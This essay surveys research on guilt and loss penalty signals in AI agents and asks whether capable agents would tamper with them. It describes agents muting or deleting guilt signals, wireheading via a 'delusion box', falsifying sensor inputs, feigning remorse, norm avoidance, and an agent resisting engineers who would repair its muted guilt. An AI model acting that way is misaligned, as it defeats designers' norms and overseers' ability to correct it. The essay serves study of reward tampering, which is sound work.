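# Would an AI agent built to feel guilt or loss tamper with the feeling instead of obeying the norm?

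## What an internal penalty signal is, and three ways round it

An internal penalty signal is a quantity inside an agent that rises when the agent breaks a norm, or expects to, and counts against the action when the agent learns or chooses. Guilt and the fear of loss play this role in people. Researchers have begun to build similar signals into artificial agents. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, for instance, Mehta and Shah (2026) subtracted a guilt term from an agent's reward whenever its gamble left a partner short.

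The hope is that an agent built to feel guilt or loss will keep a norm when nobody is watching, but it could tamper with the signal instead. Some expect a capable agent to silence its guilt, and others expect it to protect guilt as part of what it values. The agent could also leave the signal alone and argue that the norm does not cover the case. An engineer might try to prevent tampering by putting the signal where the agent cannot reach it. For a machine, "guilt" and "pain" refer to what a signal does, and the arguments do not depend on whether the machine feels anything.

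### Reward, policy and learning

Most of the debate uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a score. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, which may be negative. The reward function is the rule that sets this number for each situation and action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Learning gradually makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual, and less likely if they led to less. Many agents also learn a value function, which forecasts the reward still to come. This forecast lets an expected penalty count against an action in advance, so the signal can restrain an agent that has not yet broken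 a norm.

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning puts the critic, which produces the reward, outside the agent, in its environment. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, warned against applying that diagram directly to animals. "The critic is in an animal's head," they wrote, and they split the environment into an external part and an internal part that contains the critic. A pat on the head has to pass through the internal part before it becomes a reward signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that all of an animal's reward signals are internal to it. On this view, the agent is only the part of the organism that makes decisions, and the machinery that produces reward is another part of the same organism. An agent that can act on the outside world may be able to act on that machinery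 too.

### Outside sanctions and inner penalties

If every reward signal is internal, a fine and a pang of guilt both end up as signals inside the person. But a fine can hurt only after somebody else notices the breach, traces it to the offender and imposes the penalty, whereas guilt requires only that the offender registers the breach. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (Ayres, Bankman and Hemel, 2025) makes this point through the two meanings of "guilt". In law it is a court's finding, while in psychology it is a person's own belief that she has done wrong, and she can have either without the other. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* similarly separates self-enforcement, in which an artificial agent that has internalised a norm punishes itself, from enforcement by a third party.

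*What Deters Crime?* (Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 1,100 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States. It asked how likely they were to commit seven minor offences, from running a red light on an empty road to faking a doctor's signature, and how probable and how bad the legal, social and internal consequences would be. Expected guilt was linked to restraint more strongly than any other consequence was. Legal penalties were more weakly linked to it, and they mattered most to people who expected little guilt. I would be cautious about concluding that guilt deters people, because someone who disapproves of bribery will probably report both more guilt and less bribery. The survey answers also had a correlation of only 0.08 with apparent cheating in a paid dice game.

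The obvious way to avoid an outside sanction is to hide the offence. Hiding it doesn't prevent guilt, because the offender already knows what they did. An offender who wants the gain without the guilt has to change something inside themselves.

### Guilt and loss

Guilt is a response to breaking a norm. Psychologists tie it to particular actions and their consequences, whereas shame concerns the shortcomings of the whole person. A loss signal responds to a fall in what the agent has, whether that is resources, standing with others or bodily integrity. Singh and colleagues describe a common engineering version, in which a system monitors variables such as fuel level or temperature, acts when one crosses a threshold, and receives reward as the deficit shrinks.

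A loss signal doesn't show whether an agent has broken a norm. A robot registers a loss when it drains its battery on a legitimate errand, but not when it steals a full battery. To make loss enforce a norm, a designer has to make each breach cause a loss, for example by cutting the agent's budget each time it lies. Guilt is already a response to breaches, but it requires a component that judges whether an act was a breach, which is harder to build. That judgement is open to argument, whereas a battery reading is not, although an agent might still tamper with the gauge.

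### Suppression, reinterpretation, self-modification

Suppression means lowering or switching off the signal while continuing the conduct that caused it. A man who keeps cheating his business partner and drinks to avoid feeling bad about it is suppressing guilt. He would still agree that the cheating is wrong.

Guilt does seem to respond to this sort of treatment. In *Deceptive and open-label placebo effects in experimentally induced guilt*, Sezer, Locher and Gaab (2022) had 109 healthy volunteers write for ten minutes about a time they had wronged or hurt someone close to them. The experimenters then gave one group an inert blue pill described as a calming plant medicine, gave another the same pill truthfully described as a placebo, and gave the rest nothing. When the volunteers later closed their eyes and thought back to the episode, guilt rose less in those who had taken a pill (a standardised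 difference of 0.53, which is moderate), although the pill did nothing to repair the wrong. The trial found no significant difference between the honest and the dishonest description. Guilt was measured by questionnaire, and people without a pill had no particular reason to report relief, so some of the effect may be in what people reported rather than what they felt.

In reinterpretation, the agent leaves the signal intact but judges that the norm does not cover the case, so the signal does not fire, or fires and carries little weight. An office worker who would never take ten pounds from the petty cash takes home ten pounds' worth of printer paper and thinks of it as a perk. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) propose that people want to gain from cheating but also to keep thinking of themselves as honest. How much an act damages that self-image depends on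 its context and its "plasticity", roughly how far it allows a kinder description. Mann and colleagues cite experiments in which people cheated more readily for tokens with a cash value than for cash itself.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a similar behaviour in artificial agents called "norm avoidance", where an agent brings about a norm's defeat, so that the norm no longer applies, instead of breaking it. The proposed methods score compliance and defeat separately, and track whether the agent or some outside cause produced the defeat. A driver who moves house to escape a residents' parking rule has avoided the norm, whereas one who parks there anyway, having decided that the rule was never meant for short stops, has reinterpreted it.

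Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own code, memory or weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network). An agent could use it to remove or weaken its penalty signal. People cannot edit themselves directly, but they can choose situations that will make them mind less. For example, a new salesman who feels bad about misleading customers might ask to join the most aggressive team because he has noticed that nobody feels bad after a year there. In people this is slow and may not work; *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes internalised norms as extremely difficult to change. A program with write access to its own files might need only a single edit.

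The three methods differ in how long they last and how many situations they cover. The drinker's guilt returns in the morning. The office worker would still feel guilty about the cash. If the salesman's plan works, he will not feel guilty about any customer again.

### Reward tampering and wireheading

AI safety researchers call this kind of interference reward tampering. The agent changes the process that produces the reward, or the information that process uses, instead of doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering by target. An agent may influence the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it, or the information the function receives about the world. The paper excludes "gaming", in which the agent exploits a badly written rule without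 touching the process. In the classic case of gaming, a boat-racing program circles one spot to collect bonus points and never finishes the race.

Wireheading is acting directly on one's own reward or penalty channel to get a better reading, regardless of what happens in the world. The name goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954. Rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for stimulation and, according to Everitt and colleagues, forgot to eat and sleep. Some authors also use the word for most of what others call tampering.

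*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets more reward the less dirt it observes. Instead of cleaning the room, the robot could find the memory address that holds the reward and write in the highest value, replace the reward function with one that returns the maximum for every state of the room, or block its view of the room. If the reward depends on what the robot believes about the room rather than on what it sees, it could edit the belief. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists similar weak points and adds the human feedback that shapes the reward.

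If a guilt signal replaces the dirt reward, overwriting the stored value is suppression, and closing one's eyes is more or less suppression too. Replacing the function is self-modification. Editing the belief is closest to reinterpretation, but the match is poor because the robot ends up with a false belief about the room, whereas an agent that reinterprets a norm may have every fact right and change only its verdict. That change is sometimes correct, because norms have exceptions. A designer will usually want an agent that can recognise them, so reinterpretation is much harder to forbid than an edit to a memory address.

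### What does the silencing

In the cases so far, the agent silences the signal itself. Training can also weaken the signal, as can a selection process that keeps some edited versions of the agent and drops others.

When an agent gets round the penalty signal by its own choice, it foresees that an action will lower the penalty and takes the action for that reason. "Wanting relief" need mean no more than this for a machine. Majha and colleagues simulated a simple version with agents that plan ahead on a small grid, where stepping on one tile replaces the reward signal with an enormous constant. Agents that could plan far enough ahead consistently went for the tile, while more limited ones sometimes missed the opportunity.

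Training can produce the same outcome without any such plan. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two fairly small language models do a task and then grade their own work, and in one condition they used the grade as the reward. Each round of training pushed the model towards whatever had just scored above its recent average, so a model that happened to grade itself generously was pushed to do so more often. When one of the models wrote summaries in this condition, its grades climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. Reward explains only part of this inflation, because the model still overrated its summaries by about 0.55 when training ignored the grades, against 0.92 when the grades were the reward. If the model produced its own guilt reading, and training favoured low readings, the same mechanism would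 lower the reading. Habituation in people is roughly similar. *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2007) notes that feelings tend to go numb with repetition, which happens without anyone deciding on it.

Selection can weaken the penalty across a population of agents. Singh and colleagues had agents learn over a lifetime from different reward functions, and searched for the function whose agents did best on a separate measure, which they call fitness. If fitness were sales and liars sold more, the search would settle on a function that penalises lying only weakly, even though every agent responded faithfully to whatever guilt it had. Selection can also strengthen the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell report that many scientists regard human moral feeling as a product of natural selection, which favoured people with an inner incentive to cooperate.

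Only the agent's own choice requires an agent that wants relief. Training and selection could weaken the signal even in an agent that would never want to lose its guilt, so finding a weakened signal does not show that the agent wanted it weaker. In practice the distinction may be unclear. Everitt and colleagues remark that competence often precedes comprehension, and an agent could learn to tamper effectively well before it could represent tampering as a plan.

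### A worked example

The dispute over choice is easier to follow with numbers. Kaplow and Shavell's model of guilt supplies the form. A person gets utility *u* from committing an act and suffers guilt *g* if and only if she commits it; not acting is worth 0. With guilt as the only moral feeling in play, she acts only if *u* − *g* is greater than 0, that is, only if the gain exceeds the guilt. (Their full model adds a pleasant feeling of virtue for refraining, which raises the bar further.)

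Suppose breaking the norm gains the agent 10, guilt subtracts 15, and obeying yields 0. Breaking the norm openly is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, which is worse than obeying. The agent obeys because it predicts the guilt, so it never feels it. Any guilt of 10 or more gives the same result, on Kaplow and Shavell's convention that a person who is indifferent does not act, so the signal could lose a third of its strength without changing the agent's conduct.

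In their model, society instils guilt beforehand, at a cost, and the person treats its size as fixed when she decides. If guilt is fixed at 15 and the agent can only obey the norm or openly violate it, the agent obeys.

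## How guilt and loss have been built into artificial agents

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, guilt is a given number, but an engineer has to write code that calculates it. The code must detect when the agent has done wrong and measure how badly, and the result must affect what the agent learns or chooses. Existing designs differ mainly in where this code gets its information, which determines how far an agent could influence its own guilt. In most of them, the agent cannot alter the guilt signal directly because its only possible actions are moves in a game.

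### Guilt subtracted from reward

The most direct design works out the guilt after each action and subtracts it from the reward that the agent learns from. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, took their formula from economists who treat guilt as the disappointment a person causes someone else:

penalty = −θ × max(0, what the partner expected − what the partner got)

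Here θ (theta) is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. If the partner does better than expected, the agent gets neither a penalty nor a bonus. The agent estimates what the partner expected by averaging the partner's payoff over the possible outcomes, using one belief about whether the partner will cooperate and another about whether the partner thinks the agent will.

The test was a game called Stag Hunt. In one version, two hunters who go after a stag together get 40 points each. If one hunts the stag alone while the other traps hares, the stag hunter gets 0 and the trapper gets 30. If both trap hares, they get 20 each. Hunting the stag together is best for both, but trapping hares is safer, so ordinary learning agents can settle on trapping hares.

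Suppose the agent puts even odds on both beliefs. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and the partner's expected payoff is 22.5. If both trap hares, the partner gets 20, which is 2.5 short. With θ at 10 this costs the agent 25, so its own 20 turns into −5, and it would have done better to hunt the stag alone and get 0. Any sensitivity above 8 has this effect, and the stag then becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. (The experiment used 200.)

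The result depends on the agent's beliefs. If it gives each belief a probability of one in four, it estimates that the partner expected about 19.4. The partner gets more than that when both trap hares, so the agent then feels no guilt, however large θ is. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such agents must raise this estimate during training. In their simulations, agents that kept revising these beliefs hunted the stag more often after 500 rounds than guilt-averse agents that never revised their view of what the partner expected. The advantage was clearest when both players started out unlikely to cooperate.

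The agent cannot edit these beliefs, because a fixed rule updates them from the observed play. But the rule shifts the agent's belief about what its partner expects towards whatever the agent has just done. An agent that keeps trapping hares can therefore come to believe that its partner expects nothing else, and its guilt fades. If it is certain that its partner will hunt the stag and that the partner doesn't expect it to help, it can leave the partner with nothing and feel no guilt. The paper doesn't test for this, but it follows from the update rule.

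### Measuring how much guilt to add

Nguyen and colleagues chose the weight θ by hand. Mehta and Shah instead tried to measure a suitable weight in people, using records of 40 volunteers who had played a gambling game in a brain scanner. The volunteers chose between a sure payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. The volunteers rated their happiness every few rounds. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad outcome when the volunteer, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

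The estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with no guilt at all and with several times the estimate. Although the paper calls the weight "neurally calibrated", the calculation used only the behavioural records, not brain images. The units are also odd, because the estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome but the agents use it to multiply an amount of money.

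In the simulation, two agents take turns deciding for both. If an agent gambles and its partner's payout falls below the lottery's average, the agent loses reward equal to the shortfall times the guilt weight. Suppose a lottery is equally likely to pay 35 or 5, for an average of 20. When the partner draws 5, the shortfall is 15, and the decider loses about 16.8 at the measured weight. This happens half the time, so guilt reduces the decider's reward from gambling by about 8.4 on average. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore take any sure payment above about 11.6. Without guilt, the threshold would be 20.

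| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 (no guilt) | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 (measured) | 45.9% |
| Human volunteers | 48.4% |

The finding that more guilt produced more caution seems solid, but the case for the measured weight is weaker. Each row for the agents comes from a single training run, so the difference between the results for weights of 1 and 1.118 may be partly luck. The volunteers were also more cautious than any of the agents, and Mehta and Shah tested no weight above 1.118, so a larger one might have matched people better. A matching rate of safe choices also would not imply matching guilt, since people avoid gambles partly because they dislike risking their own money.

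The agents with the measured weight built up less total guilt than those with a weight of 1 (2.86 against 3.11) because they gambled less often. A low guilt reading can therefore come from better conduct, so anyone looking for tampering would have to check the conduct as well as the reading. These agents could not have tampered, since their only actions were "safe" and "risky".

### Guilt as self-punishment

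If guilt makes an agent give something up, competitors without guilt may do better. In *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues worked out when a population would keep it. Each of their agents has a threshold and a counter that goes up by one with every wrong the agent commits. When the counter reaches the threshold, the agent punishes itself by giving up points, which lowers the counter. Some agents have a threshold of zero and punish themselves after every wrong, while others have an infinite threshold and never do.

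The agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one agent defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Agents tend to copy high scorers, so successful strategies spread. The most important guilt-prone strategy defects once, takes a penalty for it, and cooperates from then on.

If guilt deducts 2 points, the reformed agent playing against a defector who feels no guilt loses those 2 points and then 9 more over the remaining rounds, ending at −11, while the defector collects 18. When agents felt guilt regardless of what their partner did, defectors who felt none took over the simulated population at every size of penalty.

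In the second version of the model, an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or has also shown guilt. It keeps defecting against a defector that shows no guilt, and both end with 0. When two guilt-prone agents meet, each loses 2 for the first round and then earns 9, for a total of 7. Defectors can no longer exploit guilt-prone agents, who do better with each other than defectors do among themselves.

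The size of the guilt penalty still matters. With these payoffs, by Pereira and colleagues' formula, guilt-prone agents can compete successfully against every kind of defector if the penalty is between 1 and 9 points. Above 9, guilt cancels everything that two reformed agents gain by cooperating. Below 1, the threat is an agent that feels guilty and loses points after every round but keeps defecting. If the penalty is half a point, this agent gains 18 points from a reformed partner and loses only 5 to guilt, so it still comes out ahead by defecting. If the penalty is 2 points, it loses 20 and ends up with a net loss.

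*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) deducts from an agent's payoff for the effort of watching a partner for signs of guilt. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, agents whose guilt depends on the partner lose ground to agents who feel guilty regardless, because the second group avoids this deduction. Remorseless defectors then exploit the unconditionally guilty agents. If the deductions for watching and for guilt are both small enough, agents with partner-dependent guilt can displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again. Unconditional guilt never became established in these populations.

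Guilt did better when agents could meet only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, guilt-prone agents formed clusters and so dealt mostly with others like themselves. Partner-dependent guilt dominated the grid over a wide range of payoff deductions for guilt, roughly 1 to 8, when the deduction for watching a partner was small and the benefit of cooperation was modest. On networks with a few highly connected members, even unconditional guilt became common if cooperation brought a large benefit.

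No agent in these models can lower its own threshold to feel better. The population loses guilt through selection, as agents copy higher-scoring agents that feel no guilt.

The results also rest on the assumption that signs of guilt are honest. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who did not take part in the research, objects that it is "basically free" for a chatbot to say it is sorry. A misaligned system could feign remorse and then offend again. In the model, this system would be an agent that shows guilt but keeps defecting, with the penalty for guilt set to zero. A partner who trusts the apology would lose a point in every round.

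### Guilt that removes options

If guilt is subtracted from an agent's reward, a large enough gain can outweigh it. Some designs avoid this by using guilt to restrict which actions the agent may take.

*An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), by Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, describes a prototype that builds guilt into armed military robots. Guilt is a variable that rises when a strike does more damage than the robot estimated beforehand. As the variable passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons, and at the maximum it loses all of them. The robot has no action that resets the variable, and the variable does not fall while the robot is in the field. Human operators may override the restriction, but they have to take responsibility for doing so.

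Emery Neufeld's norm-guided agent, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes and extends, tracks norm violations separately from reward. The agent learns to predict how much reward and how many violations each action will bring. It discards every action whose expected violations exceed a ceiling, then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If every action exceeds the ceiling, it keeps only those with the fewest expected violations.

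Suppose a delivery robot can earn a reward of 1,000 by a route that involves one violation, or 10 by a route that involves none. If the designer sets a ceiling of zero on expected violations, the robot takes the route worth 10, and would do so even if the other were worth a million. The Pinocchio thesis recommends keeping violations separate from rewards in this way because, when rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. It also advises against discounting future violations in tasks of limited length, so that a violation at the end counts as much as one at the start. A ceiling above zero gives weaker protection. If the designer allows half a violation on average, the robot may take a route with a 30 per cent chance of one, and it will choose whichever permitted route has the highest reward.

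A separate component counts violations by comparing labels on each situation with a list of norms the designer supplied, and the agent cannot tamper with the count. The agent can still practise norm avoidance. The thesis discusses a "vegan" version of the game Pac-Man, in which the agent must not eat ghosts but may eat an orange ghost right next to it, as self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts, and eating them this way does not count as a violation.

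The thesis extends the design so that a human operator can also switch individual norms on or off. The agent sees the setting as part of its situation and adapts to it. Because an intruder could misuse such a switch, the thesis suggests not having one for the most sensitive norms.

### A body that can be damaged

A robot's loss signals could come from threats to its own body. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that they would have to keep within safe limits, much as an animal regulates its temperature and energy. They argued that such a robot might come to care about what it does, because its actions would affect its own survival. They did not present a working robot that obeyed norms for fear of damage.

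In this design the signal comes from sensors throughout the body, and anything that threatens the body can trigger it. Unlike the game-playing agents, the robot must be able to change the quantities its sensors measure in order to look after itself. It has to recharge when its energy is low and move away when it gets too hot. But covering a heat sensor also lowers the reading, and a robot that can handle its own body may be able to do that.

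### Norms that nobody wrote down

The designs for guilt all need someone to specify beforehand what counts as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues count disappointing a partner, and Neufeld counts breaking any norm on a list. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that designers can never finish such a list. They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. If a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens when a hurricane destroys the crop, the parties would probably still agree that the seller is excused, because law and culture fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can reproduce the reasoning people use to connect a contract to these wider norms.

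Guilt of this kind would respond to breaches that no designer had listed. Feeling it would also take far more judgement than applying a formula with one parameter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish systems that score well on a flawed reward function at people's expense from "strongly strategic" ones that might rewrite the function, alter their own hardware or manipulate people. An agent that understood norms well enough to feel guilty about unlisted breaches might be closer to the strongly strategic kind than any of the agents described so far.

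A designer could also try to make guilt last by giving the agent a running total of remorse instead of a single deduction. The total would grow by the gap between what the agent did and the better thing it could have done, and it would influence later decisions. Such an agent might learn to display remorse only because the display reduces the penalty, without changing its other behaviour. If the penalty were too strong, the agent might stop acting altogether.

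### When the penalty is out of reach

An experiment with ordinary penalties came close to that last outcome. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, that follows a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. For instance, members may have to leave by the left door or move only on even-numbered turns. The newcomer has two goals, typically to reach a seat or counter and then to leave. A red cross appears for one turn on anyone who breaks the norm.

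This penalty is an outside sanction and was not built as guilt, but the learning agent receives it in the same form as Mehta and Shah's agents receive guilt, as a number subtracted from reward. Each goal adds 10 to the reward, while each step subtracts 0.1, a collision 5 and a norm violation 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals. The agent can only move in four directions or wait, and none of these actions can alter the penalty itself, as a designer worried about tampering would want.

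Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two types of neural network, a plain network and a convolutional one, which is better suited to reading maps. Each type learned each of the 50 norms separately, over a million steps. The researchers then repeated the training without penalties. In the results below, "task success" gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals, and "success within the norm" requires both goals and no violation.

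| Learner | Penalties | Task success | Success within the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain network | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional network | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Penalties eliminated almost all of the plain network's task success, and its gain in the last column was from 10 to 12 of 150 test episodes. The convolutional network gained a little more. In settings not seen in training, both networks had a 2 per cent rate of success within the norm with penalties, no better than without them.

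Much of the explanation seems to be that the agents stood still. With penalties in force, both learners waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in roughly a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing else. Waiting carries a very small penalty and rarely breaks a norm. An agent can therefore avoid violations without suppression, reinterpretation or self-modification, while still not doing what the designer wanted. The comparison cannot show how much of the waiting was due to the norm penalty, because the version without penalties also removed the penalty for collisions. The agents may have waited partly to avoid collisions.

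Even with the penalty, the learning agents could have earned more reward by completing the task than by waiting. A planning program given the norm completed every test without a violation, so a compliant route always existed, but the learners failed to find it. When Li and colleagues kept the penalties and added a reward for each step towards the goal, task success recovered to 39.0 per cent for the plain network and 54.7 per cent for the convolutional one. Success without a violation stayed low, at 8.7 and 7.3 per cent, so the agents had started moving again without learning the norm.

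Stating the norm outright makes a large difference, at least for a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without breaking the norm in 44.0 per cent of tests when it had to work out the norm from what it saw in the community, and in 90.7 per cent when Li and colleagues stated it.

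## The view that a capable agent will silence its guilt

In the worked example, the agent could only obey the norm or break it openly, and it obeyed. Some researchers expect a capable agent to find a third option, which is to silence its guilt. A penalty signal gives the agent a reason to keep the signal low. It can do that by behaving well or by interfering with the signal, and an agent that cares only about the signal will do whichever is easier.

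For a weak agent, behaving well is usually easier than tampering, because the agent may not know how its guilt signal works or may be unable to reach it. A more capable agent can find more ways to tamper, and only one of them has to be easier than obeying the norm. The agent need not resent the norm or want to hurt anyone. Ring and Orseau remark in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that an agent that reprograms the hardware behind its reward is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job".

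### When the agent can mute its guilt

Breaking the norm still gains the agent 10, and guilt still subtracts 15. Suppose the agent can now mute the guilt signal, but doing so subtracts 3, perhaps for the effort of finding the right file. Muting the signal and then breaking the norm leaves it with 10 − 3 = 7, while obeying leaves it with 0, so it mutes the signal.

The designer might respond by raising the guilt from 15 to 100:

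| Option | Guilt of 15 | Guilt of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 |
| Break the norm openly | −5 | −90 |
| Mute the signal, then break the norm | 7 | 7 |

The harsher guilt makes open violation much worse, but the agent wasn't going to violate openly anyway.

In general, let *c* be the utility the agent loses by muting its guilt, with *u* again the gain from breaking the norm and *g* the guilt. Muting the guilt and then breaking the norm is worth *u* − *c*, which beats obeying whenever *c* is less than *u*, however large the guilt is. If *g* is smaller than *c*, the agent would rather feel the guilt than mute it. The agent therefore breaks the norm whenever *u* exceeds the smaller of *g* and *c*. Here *c* is 3, so raising the guilt above 3 does not restrain the agent any further.

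The same guilt that restrains one agent may not restrain a more capable successor. If muting the guilt lowers a less capable agent's utility by 12, muting it and breaking the norm leaves the agent with −2, so it obeys. A designer who tested only that agent would see perfect obedience, and might not suspect that the agent obeyed only because muting would lower its utility so much.

How long the muting lasts also matters. Suppose permanently deleting the signal lowers the agent's utility by 30, and each violation raises it by 10. Deleting the signal for a single violation leaves the agent worse off, but after five violations it is ahead by 20. To deter an agent that can modify itself, muting must lower its utility by more than all the later violations could raise it.

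The rule assumes that muting always works. Suppose it fails one time in ten and leaves the agent with its full guilt. With guilt at 15, muting and breaking the norm is still worth 10 − 3 − 1.5 = 5.5 on average. With guilt at 100, it is worth −3, so the agent obeys. Guilt of 70 or more is enough to make the agent obey, so stronger guilt can still help when muting is unreliable.

A designer could also treat muting as a breach that triggers guilt. If 15 points of guilt register before the signal goes quiet, the penalty for muting rises from 3 points to 18 and the agent obeys. This works only if the signal detects the act as muting. An agent that wanted a low reading would look for a method that the signal doesn't detect.

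### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau considered what ideal agents would do if they could freely alter their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which every observation passes through. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step while continuing to act on the world.

Their reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI, a mathematical model of an optimal reinforcement learner, would similarly find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users wanted.

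If the reward is 1 when the agent feels no guilt and falls as guilt rises, the agent will program the box to give a reading of no guilt. It has to alter only the reward, not the rest of each observation, so it may suppress its guilt while still knowing that it is hurting someone. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

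The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore expect more reward from using the box whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*).

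An agent that expects an average of 0.8 without the box will therefore use it once it is 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and perhaps sooner. If unavoidable mistakes lower that expected average to 0.2, being 56 per cent sure is enough. So harsher guilt can make an agent quicker to mute the signal if it can't escape the guilt by behaving well.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem if the goal concerns what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent tries to obtain a particular set of observations as quickly as possible, and it uses the box when that is faster than acting on the world. An agent whose goal is to see a contented partner could program the box to display a contented partner. A third agent, designed to seek predictable observations, would use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence.

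Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, and it can't learn about the world outside the box from invented observations. Such an agent would want an accurate guilt reading if it could learn something new from it about the harm it had done, but it would have no particular reason to do less harm.

These first agents risked nothing by using the box, because nothing in the environment could damage them. Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. With the box available, the reward-seeking agent can guarantee itself full reward for as long as its code survives. Under simplifying conditions, its best strategy is therefore the same as that of an agent that only has to preserve its code. Engineers who tried to repair the muted guilt would threaten that agent, so it would have a reason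 to stop them.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, and their agents have an idealised ability to plan that no real computer may be able to match. Their agents also control their entire reward, whereas the agent in the worked example can mute its guilt but can't fake its gains. Such partial control could be worse for the people around the agent than full control. A sales agent that can write its own reward has no reason to cheat a customer for the commission, because it no longer needs to sell anything. The agent in the worked example still gains from cheating, so it mutes its guilt and then cheats.

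### The sensor, the function and the inputs

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe the same problem with a chess-playing agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors to always report the highest reward.

Their model distinguishes the reward that a judge gives from the reward that the agent observes, and a "self-delusion function" maps the first to the second. When the sensors work normally, the function leaves the reward unchanged, but an agent that tampers with its sensors can make every observed reward a 1. For guilt, the original value might be 15 and the observed value 0. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the action with the best expected *observed* value, so the original 15 affects its choice only as long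 as the sensor registers it. The argument holds only if the agent can alter the sensor and confidently predicts that the altered sensor will give a good reading.

An agent could tamper with more than its sensor. Everitt and colleagues ask when a reinforcement learning agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper with the reward function or that function's inputs, meaning that tampering helps it achieve something else. An agent with a guilt signal has such a goal if tampering lowers the guilt it expects to feel and it wants that guilt to be low.

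An agent using Nguyen and colleagues' guilt formula could tamper with the function by setting θ, its sensitivity to guilt, to zero. It could also tamper with the inputs by entering a falsely low figure for what its partner expected. Arkin and Ulam's military robot could reduce its guilt by overestimating the damage before each strike.

An engineer could put θ in memory that the agent cannot write to, but the agent might still supply the formula with false figures. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a design that removes the agent's incentive to change its reward function, because the agent judges possible futures by its current one.

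### An agent that has to work out its goal

Both the delusion box and the altered sensor involve agents that want reward by definition. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) instead begin with an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Its designers send a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can rule this out, because the agent learns about its goal only through the reward.

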